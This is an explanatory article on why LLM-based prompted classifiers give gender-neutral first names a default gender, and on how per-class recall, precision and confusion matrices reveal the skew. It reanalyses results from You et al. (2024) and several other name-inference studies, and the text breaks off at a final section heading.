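# Why language models give neutral names a gender: default labels in prompted classifiers and how to detect them

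## What a default label is and how recall and precision reveal it

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. A user can have it sort items into categories by writing out the categories and the item, then reading the model's continuation as the answer. A model that works from such instructions, without training on labelled examples of the task, is a prompted classifier. Researchers use prompted classifiers to sort first names into male, female and sometimes neutral. A neutral name is one that parents give to substantial numbers of both sexes.

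A model's default label is the one it gives when the input does not determine the answer, as when it is asked the gender of the name Alex. A model has a default-label skew when it gives one label to most of the unclear cases and hardly ever uses another. Some models give nearly all neutral names the same gender and almost never answer "neutral", while others answer "neutral" or "unknown" for nearly everything, including names that clearly lean one way. A model with either skew can still get a respectable share of answers right, so detecting the skew requires counting more than the total number of correct answers.

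### How a prompted classifier labels a name

*Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested how five language models predict "the gender association of the given name". The prompt defined a male name as one "predominantly associated with males", defined a female name in the same way, and defined a neutral name as one "not predominantly associated with any single gender". It requested one of the three words in lowercase and ended with the name and an empty gender field for the model to fill.

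The model then computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. At temperature zero, which turns off randomness, it answers with the most probable continuation. This can turn a slight preference for one label into the same answer every time. Suppose that for each of a hundred neutral names, a model gives "female" a probability of 40%, "male" 35% and "neutral" 25% (the numbers are invented). It will answer "female" for all hundred names.

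People accept this because the method is cheap and needs no name database. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, paid about $28 in total fees to run two commercial models on roughly 40,000 names each. They list audits that depend on inferred gender or race, covering who gets cited, who gets hired, and who sits in legislatures or holds public office. Researchers also use the method to study authorship. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to infer economists' gender from their names in a study of how researchers reacted to a list of words flagged by the US government. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) used GPT-4o mini on 1,000 author names per year to estimate how many authors in a historical Japanese corpus were women.

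Prompted classifiers also label inputs other than names, in datasets that people would otherwise label by hand. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four chatbots label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments for topic, sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm, and default labels appeared there too.

### What the label describes

A gender label on a name describes how a population uses that name and does not establish the identity of anyone who has it. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of coauthorship in computer science, states that names are strings of letters with no gender of their own, only an association that varies by culture and over time. For example, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues note in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) that Nicola and Andrea tend to be boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany.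 The documentation for *nomquamgender (nqg)*, a PyPI tool whose name means "name rather than gender", recommends the wording "gendered female" and "gendered male".

A neutral name does not mean that a person is non-binary, since a woman, a man or someone who is neither may be called Alex. As Gautam and colleagues argue, nobody can therefore measure how often name-based labels are wrong about people without asking those people. A test built on birth records measures only whether the model's answer matches the recorded use of the name.

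Even that narrower test depends on where "neutral" begins. You et al. counted a name as neutral in a given year if girls and boys each made up at least 10% of the babies who received it. A name that goes to girls four times out of five is neutral by this rule, but in ordinary English it also fits the prompt's definition of a female name, "predominantly associated with females". Some of what such a test scores as error is therefore disagreement about the cut-off, and a figure for neutral names means little unless the cut-off is stated with it.

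### "Neutral" and "unknown"

The answer "neutral" means that the name is not specific to one gender, which can be right or wrong. The answer "unknown" means that the model could not or would not assign a label.

People have long confused unisex names with unknown ones. gender-guesser, a small program that looks up first names in a fixed list, returns "andy", short for androgynous, for unisex names. According to its entry in PyPI (2015), the public index of Python packages, it used to return "andy" for names missing from the list too, so it labeled rare names as unisex. The developers separated the two answers in July 2016. In the current version, "andy" means that male and female are equally probable, and "unknown" means that the name is not in the list (PyPI, *gender-guesser 0.4.0*, 2016). *The Legibility Gap* (2026), a study that infers authors' gender, also keeps these categories separate.

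Prompts can reintroduce the confusion between neutral and unknown. Pipal and colleagues offered their models "Male, Female, or Unknown", so a model could mark a name as unisex only by declining to label it. You and colleagues offered "neutral" but no "unknown", so a model with no information about a name had to guess or call it neutral. Pramanik and colleagues told their chatbots to choose "Neutral" whenever the sentiment of a comment was unclear. The same label also covered comments that really were neutral, so nobody can tell afterwards which of the two a given "Neutral" means.

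When a model may withhold labels, we also need to measure its coverage, the share of items for which it gives a usable label. Suppose a model labels 40 of 100 names and gets 36 of those right. Its coverage is 40%, and its accuracy is 90% on the names it labelled and 36% on the whole list. Pipal and colleagues call these two accuracies conditional accuracy and total accuracy. Total accuracy equals coverage times conditional accuracy.

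How researchers handle unclear names also affects their results. Rohner and colleagues let their model answer "impossible to know" and treated those authors as missing. For one of its other tools, *The Legibility Gap* assigned every name the gender with the higher probability, even though a probability near 0.5 marks a unisex name. Gautam and colleagues criticize both practices. Dropping unclear names changes the make-up of the sample, and giving them the majority label creates a systematic error. If 60% of the people called Miaoran are women, for example, the other 40% are mislabeled as women.

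### A worked example with 300 names

Take an invented test set of 100 male, 100 female and 100 neutral names, and a model that answers as follows.

| True label | Answer: male | Answer: female | Answer: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 92 | 6 | 2 | 100 |
| Female | 1 | 97 | 2 | 100 |
| Neutral | 8 | 88 | 4 | 100 |
| Total | 101 | 191 | 8 | 300 |

This is a confusion matrix, a table with the true labels as rows and the model's labels as columns. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. The orientation varies between sources, so it is worth checking before reading another matrix. *Metrics and scoring*, from the manual for the scikit-learn software library, also puts the true labels in rows, while *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts the model's labels there. If a model can also answer "unknown", the table gains a column but no row, because "unknown"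 is never the true label of a name.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is (92 + 97 + 4) / 300 = 193/300, or 64.3%. That score is mediocre, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

Recall works along a row. Of the names that truly belong to a class, it is the share to which the model gives that label. Male recall is 92%, female recall 97% and neutral recall 4%. (You and colleagues report these figures as the "accuracy" for each gender.)

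Precision is calculated down a column, as the share of names given a label that belong to that class. The model labeled 191 names "female" and was right about 97 of them, so female precision is 50.8%. Male precision is 92 of 101, or 91.1%, and neutral precision is 4 of 8, or 50%. The female class has the highest recall in the table but a precision of barely one half, because the model labeled 88 neutral names "female".

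F1 is the harmonic mean of a class's precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and stays close to the lower of the two. It is 0.92 for male, 0.67 for female and 0.07 for neutral. A macro average is the mean of a measure over the classes, with each class weighted equally however many names it contains. The macro-F1 here is 0.55.

That last number, the macro F1, depends on which of two formulas is used. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found both in use under the same name. The first averages the F1 scores of the classes and gives 0.55. The second averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives 0.64 for the same table. The gap between them can reach 0.5. Opitz and Burst recommend the first, which scikit-learn also uses, because the second gives overly high scores to classifiers whose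 errors all run in one direction, as they do with a default-label skew.

The bias ratio measures overuse and underuse of a label directly. Pramanik and colleagues define it as how often the model gives a label divided by how often the human reference labels contain it. "Female" has a ratio of 191/100 = 1.91 and "neutral" has 8/100 = 0.08. The ratio equals recall divided by precision (0.97/0.508 = 1.91 for "female"), so it adds no information to them, but it is quicker to read. A value of 1 means the model gives the label as often as the reference labels do, though possibly to the wrong names.

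The one-gender share is calculated from the neutral row alone. It is the percentage of neutral names labeled male or female that receive the more common of those two labels. Here the model gave 96 neutral names a gender and labeled 88 of them female, so the share is 91.7%. The share can range from 50%, an even split, to 100%. It does not show which gender was more common, so a report must also state that.

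### The same errors on a different mix of names

Few real lists are one-third neutral. Suppose the same model, with the same error rates, meets 475 male, 475 female and 50 neutral names. (The exact rates produce fractions of a name, such as 28.5 male names labelled female.)

| Measure | 100 male, 100 female, 100 neutral | 475 male, 475 female, 50 neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 90.0% |
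| Macro-F1 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Female precision | 50.8% | 86.4% |
| Female bias ratio | 1.91 | 1.12 |
| Neutral precision | 50.0% | 9.5% |
| Neutral bias ratio | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Neutral recall | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| One-gender share | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The model has not changed at all, and it now looks good. Accuracy is 90%. Female precision, which had pointed straight at the problem, is up to 86%. The reason is visible once the precision is written out for M male, F female and N neutral names:

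female precision = 0.97F / (0.06M + 0.97F + 0.88N)

The rates stay fixed while N shrinks, so real female names far outnumber the neutral names mislabeled as female. Even the neutral bias ratio improves, from 0.08 to 0.42, but only because 19 of the 21 names that the model now labels neutral are male or female. Neutral precision does fall, to 9.5%, but this indicates how far to trust a "neutral" answer and doesn't show where the neutral names went. Only neutral recall and the neutral row itself still show the full size of the fault.

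Opitz proves more generally that recall does not depend on how common each class is, while accuracy, precision and macro-F1 all do. When there are only a few classes, Opitz advises reporting the recall of each one. Anyone who knows the full rows of error rates and the likely mix of names in a new dataset can use the formula above to work out the precision to expect there, but they cannot work out the error rates from old precision figures.

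Neutral recall also has a limit. It shows how many neutral names the model mislabels, but only the full neutral row shows which gender they are given. If that row changes from 8, 88, 4 to 48, 48, 4, neutral recall is still 4% and accuracy still 64.3%, but the one-gender share drops from 91.7% to 50%. This matters for a study that counts women among authors, because the first model adds 88 names to the female column and 8 to the male one, while the second adds 48 to each. Macro-F1 is misleading here, since it is slightly higher for the lopsided model (0.55 against 0.54).

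High neutral recall doesn't prove that a model classifies names well either. A model that labels all 300 names "neutral" has a neutral recall of 100%, an accuracy of 33.3% and a neutral bias ratio of 3.

At the opposite extreme, a model that never answers "neutral" can still label all 200 male and female names in the balanced set correctly and reach 66.7% accuracy, slightly more than the model in the example. Its neutral recall is zero, and its neutral precision is zero divided by zero, which scikit-learn sets to zero by convention. Such a model can't score above 66.7% on this set, but the maximum rises with the share of gendered names. On a list of 475 male, 475 female and 50 neutral names, it is 95%.

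A classifier that labels every male and female name correctly but gives every neutral name a gender scores 100% on a test with no neutral names. The Japanese authorship study tested GPT-4o mini on 50 male and 50 female names drawn at random from each of four datasets, and its average accuracy was 0.937. This is decent evidence that the model can tell typical men's names from typical women's names. But a model that labelled every neutral name in the catalogue male, or every one female, could have earned the same score, because the test included only male and female names.

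## The 2024 test of male, female and neutral names

Two models can have opposite defaults on the same names with the same prompt. You et al. (2024) found this when they asked five language models to label first names from American, Canadian and French birth records as male, female or neutral. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 correctly labeled more than nine in ten of the male and female US names but fewer than one in six of the neutral ones. Llama 2 answered "neutral" for almost every name, including names that parents give almost only to boys.

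All five models are now old. Anthropic retired one, Claude 3 Haiku, on April 20, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Pipal and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models answer "unknown" for most Chinese names. The numbers below are good evidence that both kinds of skew occur, but they don't measure the error rates of any model a reader would use today.

### From birth records to test names

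The names come from public records of babies born in the United States, the province of Alberta (which the paper calls "Canada") and France. You and colleagues calculated the shares of girls and boys for each name and birth year. In addition to the 10% rule for neutral names, they labelled a name female if at least 85% of the babies given it were girls, and male if at least 85% were boys. In their example, five girls and fifteen boys are named Harry in one year, so the name is 25% female and counts as neutral for that year.

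Neutral names are scarce in older records, so the researchers drew equal numbers of male, female and neutral names for every year.

| Records | Birth years | Names per label per year | Total entries | Test entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1914–2022 | 300 | 98,100 | 9,810 |
| Alberta | 2013–2020 | 273 | 6,552 | 672 |
| France | 1908–2022 | 32 | 11,040 | 1,380 |

Each entry is a name in a particular year, so one name can appear many times. A third of each test set is neutral, as in the balanced worked example, so a model that gives every name the same label again scores 33.3%, and one that never labels a name "neutral" scores at most 66.7%.

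### Five prompted models and three trained ones

The prompted classifiers were GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral AI, and Claude 3 Haiku. Each received the prompt described in the previous section. The paper gives the exact model versions but no temperature setting, so readers can't tell how much randomness went into the answers.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller, older language models (BERT, RoBERTa and a character-based variant), training them further on about 80% of the labelled entries from each country. BERT had 78,480 labelled US entries from which to learn how the study separated neutral names from male and female ones, while the prompted models had only a one-sentence definition.

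The US results, in percent, are below. The last column is calculated from the recalls, as explained further down, and does not appear in the paper.

| Model | Male recall | Female recall | Neutral recall | Accuracy | Lowest possible neutral precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6 | 96.7 | 16.0 | 68.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 13.0 | 67.6 | 55.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.7 | 30.0 | 71.7 | 66.9 |
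| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.6 | 85.8 | 53.3 | 67.9 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 99.7 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| BERT (fine-tuned) | 84.5 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 88.1 | 77.5 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 barely beat the 66.7% accuracy that a model could reach without ever answering "neutral". Mixtral had almost the same accuracy but made different mistakes. It found over half of the neutral names but missed more than a third of the male ones.

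Llama 2 and Llama 3 differed strikingly on neutral names, although they come from the same company and the researchers used the 70-billion-parameter version of each (parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training). Llama 2 found 99.7% of the neutral names, while Llama 3 found 13.0%. But Llama 2 labelled only about 63 of the 3,270 male entries "male", so it is nearly useless as a classifier despite having the best neutral recall in the table.

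### How often a "neutral" answer was right

The paper reports recall for each class but not precision. Because the three classes are the same size, the recalls still limit the possible values of precision for the neutral class.

Take 100 names of each class, and let M, F and N be the male, female and neutral recalls in percent. The model correctly answers "neutral" N times. It makes 100 − M errors on male names and 100 − F errors on female names, and at worst every one of those errors was also a "neutral" answer. So

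neutral precision ≥ N / (N + (100 − M) + (100 − F))

This gives 16.0 / (16.0 + 8.4 + 3.3), or 57.8%, for GPT-3.5 and 99.7 / (99.7 + 98.1 + 93.6), or 34.2%, for Llama 2. These are lower bounds, because the true precision is higher if some of the errors on male names were "female" answers or some of the errors on female names were "male" answers.

The bound is probably close to the true value for Llama 2, since You et al. report that the model put nearly all names in the neutral category. A model that answered "neutral" at random would be right 33.3% of the time on this test set, so a "neutral" answer from Llama 2 gave almost no information about the name.

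GPT-3.5 seldom answered "neutral", but when it did, it was right more often than not, and possibly far more often. By the same arithmetic, "neutral" made up between 5.3% and 9.2% of all its answers, although a third of the names were neutral. On the French names, the lower bound on the share of correct "neutral" answers drops to 37.3% for GPT-3.5 and 34.0% for Llama 3, so most of those answers may have been wrong.

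All of these bounds depend on the list having equal numbers of male, female and neutral names. If GPT-3.5 had the same recall for each label on a list of 475 male, 475 female and 50 neutral names, its neutral precision could be as low as 12.6%.

### The gender given to neutral names

GPT-3.5 mislabelled 84% of the neutral US names, but You et al. do not report how many it labelled male and how many female. The paper and its appendices give one recall per class and no confusion matrix, so readers cannot calculate the one-gender share or tell which gender the model assigned more often.

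The published figures leave the number of "female" labels very uncertain, which matters to anyone who wants to count women. On 300 names, 100 of each class, GPT-3.5 could have given that label anywhere from 97 to 189 times. The range for the combined error is much narrower. Assuming the model used only the three permitted words, between 31% and 34% of its male and female labels were wrong, mostly because the name was neutral.

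GPT-3.5's higher recall for female names (96.7% against 91.6% for male names) doesn't show that it leaned towards "female" in general. The male names in the sample may have been harder, and a model can treat clear and unclear names differently. The researchers link to their code, so someone could rerun the models with downloadable weights (both Llamas and Mixtral) and count the answers. Claude 3 Haiku is no longer available through Anthropic's own service.

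### Adding the year of birth

The gender associated with a name can change over time, so including the birth year should help a model classify it. In the US records, Victory was male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016. You et al. repeated the whole test with the birth year in the prompt. The table gives recall for neutral names, in percent, without and with the birth year.

| Model | United States | Alberta | France |
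|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.0 → 14.4 | 27.7 → 28.1 | 8.9 → 8.3 |
| Llama 3 | 13.0 → 6.1 | 21.4 → 28.6 | 7.2 → 6.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30.0 → 7.0 | 57.6 → 32.6 | 13.7 → 4.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.3 → 56.4 | 68.3 → 90.6 | 38.0 → 39.4 |
| Llama 2 | 99.7 → 90.4 | 100 → 100 | 91.5 → 72.0 |
| BERT (fine-tuned) | 90.6 → 91.1 | 82.1 → 74.1 | 93.0 → 92.6 |

Claude 3 Haiku lost most of its ability to identify neutral names among the US and French names. Its overall accuracy on the US names fell from 71.7% to 65.6%, which is below the highest accuracy a model could reach without ever answering "neutral".

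Mixtral's neutral recall rose sharply in Alberta, but much of the gain came from answering "neutral" more often for every kind of name. Its male recall fell from 50.5% to 35.3%, its female recall fell from 69.6% to 46.4%, and its accuracy dropped by about five points.

Judged by neutral recall alone, Llama 2 got worse when the prompt included the year, but its accuracy rose from 36.0% to 47.9%. It correctly identified 16.5% of the male US names, up from 1.9%, and 37.0% of the female ones, up from 6.4%.

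The comparison is also flawed because the prompt with the year contains an extra sentence stating that the names appear more than once and may have different labels in different years. Any of the changes in the table could come from that sentence, the year, or both. A fair test would have included the sentence in both prompts.

### Adding five examples

The researchers then tried giving the models worked examples, using a separate collection of names whose label changed over the years. It has 3,996 entries from the US (58.1% neutral), 1,308 from Alberta (82.9% neutral) and 449 from France (75.5% neutral). The table gives neutral recall in percent with no examples and with five. Neither prompt included the birth year.

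| Model | United States | Alberta | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.8 → 43.6 | 49.1 → 56.0 | 16.5 → 20.4 |
| Llama 3 | 11.9 → 14.0 | 22.3 → 36.6 | 4.1 → 9.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25.9 → 39.3 | 41.9 → 55.3 | 10.6 → 41.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32.1 → 16.8 | 46.3 → 49.2 | 14.8 → 13.6 |
| Llama 2 | 94.2 → 86.2 | 98.6 → 97.4 | 89.4 → 88.2 |

Recall on neutral names rose for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku in all three countries. On the French names, Claude 3 Haiku's neutral recall rose 30 points, while its recall fell by fewer than nine points on the female names and about four on the male ones. But Mixtral's neutral recall on the US names fell by half.

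Each example is a name with two labels, one of which is always "neutral". The US prompt has five such names, including Christie, labelled neutral and then female, and Jan, labelled neutral and then male. Without the years, the two labels for each name contradict each other. Half of the labels are "neutral", which may be enough to make the model give that answer more often, whether or not it has learned anything about names.

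GPT-3.5 did worse when birth years were added to a prompt with five examples. Its recall fell from 43.6% to about 4% for neutral US names, from 85.0% to 65.3% for male names, and from 91.9% to 67.4% for female names. A shift from one label to another would not easily explain a drop in all three. The model may have given answers outside the three permitted words, but recall figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

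Adding birth years usually lowered neutral recall on these names. The researchers write that Mixtral was the only exception, but their figures contain others. In the Alberta data, for instance, adding birth years to prompts without examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's neutral recall from 41.9% to 43.4%.

These uneven collections, in which most names are neutral, also make Llama 2 look good. It had the lowest accuracy of the five models in all three balanced tests, between 36% and 38%. Without examples or birth years, it had the highest accuracy in all three uneven collections, with 63.9% in the US, 86.0% in Alberta and 72.6% in France. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 58.1%, 82.9% and 75.5%, beating Llama 2 in France.

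### Rewording the prompt

A different wording of the prompt might have removed the skew. In an appendix, You and colleagues compared their prompt with one that began by casting the model as "a first name gender prediction tool", running both on GPT-3.5 with the 449 French entries.

| Condition | Neutral recall, original prompt | Neutral recall, role prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name only, no examples | 16.5% | 9.7% |
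| Name only, five examples | 20.4% | 17.1% |
| Name and year, no examples | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Name and year, five examples | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Without examples or years, GPT-3.5 found 56 of the 339 neutral entries under the original prompt and 33 under the role prompt. Its male and female recalls were identical under the two prompts, at 78.4% and 98.3%. So the wording affected the unclear names and left the clear ones alone, which is what one would expect if the model has a weak hold on "neutral" and firm associations for most other names. (The role prompt also contained the remark that names appear more than once, so here too more than one thing changed.)

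The researchers also tried telling the models which country the French names came from. Overall accuracy moved by no more than 2%.

The appendix shows that GPT-3.5 misses most neutral French names under either wording. The comparison covered only one model and one country, so it can't show more than that. Llama 2 would have been a more interesting case because its skew runs the other way. The paper lists the lack of prompt optimization among its limitations.

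### Which names count as neutral

The labelling rules overlap. A name that is 88% female and 12% male passes both the 10% test for neutral and the 85% test for female. The paper does not state which rule applies first. Depending on the order, the neutral class includes names that are up to 90% one sex, or only those below 85%. Without the distribution of names within that class, readers cannot work out how many of the "errors" are disagreements about the cut-off.

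Rare names are a bigger problem. The US files list girls and boys separately and, for privacy, omit counts below five, according to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*. If a name appears under both sexes and has 50 or fewer recorded babies in a year, the 10% rule always makes it neutral, because each sex has at least five babies and so at least 10% of the total. The omission can also make a neutral name look male or female. A name given to 30 boys and 4 girls is about 12% female, but the file leaves out the girls, so the name looks entirely male.

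The agency does not edit the records either. It warns that the recorded sex may be wrong and that entries such as "Unknown" and "Baby" remain in the lists as first names. A few clerical errors can make a name with forty bearers count as neutral, though they are too few to change the result for a common name like Michael.

In the Alberta data, two babies are enough to make a name neutral. Service Alberta (2015), the provincial department that publishes the list of baby names, compiles it from the birth registration forms that parents fill in, and includes names that only one child received. For 2019, *Popular and unique baby names in Alberta (Canada), 2019* (2020), a post on the baby-name blog nancy.cc, picked out Kipper and Tenacious among the girls and Gravity and Sprocket among the boys. If one girl had also been named Sprocket that year, the name would have been 50% female and therefore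 neutral. No model could be expected to know this, and a person who guessed "male" would hardly be showing a bias.

France's threshold for including a name is somewhat higher. In an edition of its names file that covers 1900 to 2017, INSEE, the national statistics office, kept a name for a given year only if at least three girls or three boys received it. It also required at least 20 bearers of one sex over a longer period. Small counts can still decide a name's label under these rules.

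Rare names probably weigh heavily in the results, because the researchers sampled names and not people. A name with ten bearers was as likely to be selected as one with ten thousand. According to the Social Security Administration's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*, the thousand most common names accounted for about 72% of US births in 2025, but they are a small part of the full list. A neutral recall of 16% on this sample is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-3.5 would have handled names like Jordan and Casey in a typical list of authors.

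*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study of ChatGPT in the role of a hiring manager, chose its neutral names much more strictly. It pooled US names since 1910 and dropped every name whose female and male shares differed by more than 50 percentage points, so at most 75% of the people with any remaining name are of one sex. It then kept the 25 most used names, including Jordan, Jamie and Riley, which appear many times in every model's training data.

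That method has drawbacks too. It pools a century of births, so a name that moved from boys to girls can count as neutral even if it was never evenly split in any one year. With 25 names, each one changes recall by four percentage points.

### Names that recur

You et al. assign labels year by year, so "male" can be the right label for a name in one entry and the wrong one in another. If Victory appears for 1933, 2000 and 2016 with a different label each time, and the prompt contains only the name, a model that always gives the same answer gets one of the three right. By the paper's description, the 3,996 US entries with changing labels came from the balanced test set of 9,810 entries, which makes them 41% of it. Given only the name, even a classifier with perfect knowledge of the records would score below 100%.

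Some of the changes are probably noise. In the Alberta data, Morley is female in 2013, neutral in 2015 and female again in 2017. When a name is rare, one or two boys could be enough to change its category.

The recurring names may also inflate BERT's results. The researchers split the entries 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets, and they do not describe keeping all the entries for one name in the same set. Names that appear several times in the test set very likely appear in the training set too, so BERT's neutral recall of 90.6% may partly reflect names it had already seen with their labels. The result shows that a model can learn the study's categories from its records, but it is weak evidence of how BERT would do on new names. The gap between BERT and the prompted models is therefore not a clean measure of what fine-tuning adds.

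Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. If the US names with changing labels are a subset of the test set, a model can't get more of them right than it got right in the whole set with the same prompt. But GPT-3.5 got about 738 neutral entries right in the subset (31.8% of 2,321) and about 523 in the full set (16.0% of 3,270). Llama 2 got about 156 male names right in the subset and about 63 in the full set. Randomness in the answers is unlikely to explain gaps this large, so either the settings or the names must have differed in a way the paper does not mention. It's safest to compare numbers only within the balanced test or within the test with examples, not between the two.

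The paper also has smaller errors. It lists 59 male and 51 female French entries with changing labels, but its recall figures only make sense if those counts are swapped (78.43% is 40 out of 51, and 98.31% is 58 out of 59). Mixtral's four French results with birth years are the same to two decimal places with and without examples, which looks like a copying error.

None of this can explain the contrast between the models, since they all labelled the same names. The balanced US results imply that GPT-3.5 answered "neutral" for at most 9.2% of the names and Llama 2 for at least 33.2%, and probably near 97%. Different cut-offs would change every recall in the table, but not the models' answers. The two models clearly had opposite defaults, though the exact size of each model's fault is uncertain.

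### The explanations that the authors offer

You et al. (2024) suggest that most of the models do badly on neutral names because their training text mainly contains binary gender labels. If documents nearly always treat a name as a man's or a woman's, a model has few examples of names described as neutral to learn from.

They propose a different cause for Llama 2. Meta tuned that model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The researchers assume this process favoured inclusive responses, so Llama 2 defaults to "neutral" when it is uncertain about a name.

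Most of the models were more accurate on recent US names with changing labels. The paper suggests that this is because recent years are better represented in the training text. But its chart of accuracy by year uses the collection in which most names are neutral, and the mix of labels may differ from year to year. A model that misses neutral names will look better in any year that has fewer of them. In Alberta, accuracy was lower on the more recent names.

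The 2024 paper tested neither the training-text explanation nor the feedback explanation. It did not examine any training data or compare Llama 2 with the version from before Meta tuned it on human feedback. That comparison would be the obvious place to start, because Llama 3 was also tuned on human-annotated examples (more than ten million, according to the paper), and it hardly ever answered "neutral".

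## Which gender becomes the default when the model must choose

The 2024 test did not establish which gender GPT-3.5 gave to the neutral names it mislabelled. Most tests of name classifiers have no neutral class. They take names of people recorded as men or women, ask for one of two labels, and report precision and recall. A woman called Alex is recorded only as a woman, not as someone with a neutral name, so the model's default shows up only in its errors. Those errors can still reveal which gender the model defaults to, if the study reports them in enough detail.

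### Reading the direction from four cells

A two-label test has four cells. Let a be the number of men's names labelled male, b men's names labelled female, c women's names labelled male, and d women's names labelled female. Male recall is a / (a + b) and male precision is a / (a + c). Female recall is d / (c + d) and female precision is d / (b + d).

Suppose a model that used to split the unclear names evenly starts to call most of them female. It now labels more of the men with these names female, so male recall falls. It also labels more of the women with these names female, so female recall rises. Male precision rises because the "male" answers lose a group with an unusually large share of women. Female precision falls because the "female" answers gain a group with an unusually large share of men. A male default has the opposite effect on all four measures.

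In a hypothetical test of 100 men and 100 women, 20 of each have gender-neutral names, and the model labels all the other names correctly.

| Unclear names labelled | a | b | c | d | Male recall | Female recall | Male precision | Female precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half male, half female | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% female | 82 | 18 | 2 | 98 | 82% | 98% | 97.6% | 84.5% |
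| 90% male | 98 | 2 | 18 | 82 | 98% | 82% | 84.5% | 97.6% |

Accuracy is 90% in every row, and F1 hardly changes. It is 0.90 for both genders in the first row, and 0.89 for one gender and 0.91 for the other in the remaining two. F1 changes so little because male F1 equals 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of men labeled correctly and b and c are the counts of the two kinds of error, which enter only as a sum. A study that ranks models by F1 can therefore give the same rank to a model that labels neutral names female and one that labels them male.

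Precision depends on the mix of names, so it can make a model look biased toward one gender when it isn't. With 900 men and 100 women, a model that mislabels 5% of each group has a precision of 99.4% for men and 67.9% for women.

Let a be the number of men labelled male, b the number of men labelled female, c the number of women labelled male, and d the number of women labelled female. Female recall is higher than male recall exactly when ac < bd, and male precision is higher than female precision exactly when cd < ab. When both are true, multiplying the inequalities and cancelling ad gives c² < b², so the model labelled more men female than women male. This holds for any mix of men and women, as long as every name gets one of the two labels.

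These errors do not prove that the model labeled the unclear names "female". They could come from names that are clear in one country and misleading in another. For example, a model that labels every Andrea "female" will mislabel many Italian men, regardless of how it labels unclear names such as Alex.

A single recall figure is even weaker evidence of which gender is the default. Pipal and colleagues ran Genderize.io, a commercial name-lookup service, on 10,000 Chinese names, first with its global setting and then with the country set to China. Female recall among the labelled names rose from 75.8% to 80.6%, which they read as a sign that the global setting leans male. But accuracy on the labelled names under the global setting was 70.4%. Because accuracy is a weighted average of male and female recall, male recall must have been below 70.4%. The global setting therefore got men's names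 wrong more often than women's, the opposite of what a male lean would do. Setting the country also cut the share of names labelled from 79.3% to 50.0%, so female recall may have risen only because the service stopped labelling hard names.

### Twenty-five models and a contradictory conclusion

*Inferring Gender from Author Names with Local LLMs* (Herrero Solana, González-Salmón and Robinson García, 2026), the largest test of open models on names, reports a pattern that conflicts with its conclusion. It tested 25 models from seven families, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, on nearly 200,000 Wikidata names from 195 countries. Results became acceptable at about 7 billion parameters and improved little beyond 12 to 14 billion. The best models had F1 scores above 0.93 for both genders.

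All the models showed "higher precision for men and higher recall for women". With two labels, this pattern indicates a tendency to classify ambiguous names as female, although the researchers take it to indicate "a tendency to classify ambiguous names as male". By the argument above, each model must have mislabelled more men than women, both in number and as a share of each group.

The phrase could also mean that men's precision was higher than men's recall, and women's recall was higher than women's precision. Each comparison is true exactly when b is larger than c, so this reading also points to "female".

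Could a third answer explain the mismatch? If the models could decline to label a name, a refusal would lower recall without touching precision, and the proof would no longer hold. The abstract doesn't mention such an option. But it is possible to construct a case that fits everything it reports, including the F1 scores:

| Names (invented) | Labelled male | Labelled female | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
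| 800 men | 728 | 8 | 64 |
| 200 women | 6 | 188 | 6 |

This model leans male, labeling 3% of the women male but only 1% of the men female, even though its F1 score is 0.95 for both genders. Precision is 99.2% for men and 95.9% for women, while recall is 91% for men and 94% for women.

The example works only if men outnumber women in the reference data and the model declines to label men's names more often than women's. With equal numbers of men and women, the conclusion fails even if the model can give a third answer. Higher female recall then means that d is larger than a, so for male precision to be higher as well (cd < ab), c must be smaller than b.

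A more mundane explanation is that someone swapped precision and recall. Reading a confusion matrix with its rows and columns exchanged swaps the two but leaves F1 unchanged, so the mistake would not show up in the headline scores. If the models actually had higher recall for men and higher precision for women, the paper's conclusion would follow.

Herrero Solana and colleagues may also have looked at ambiguous names separately and found a male default there, but the abstract presents the conclusion as an inference from precision and recall. The four counts for one of the 25 models, plus the number of names left unlabelled, would show which gender that model's errors favoured. Without these figures, the paper shows that all the models favour the same gender when labelling names, but not which one. If the study used only two labels and named the measures correctly, the models favour female.

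### People and models on Stack Overflow names

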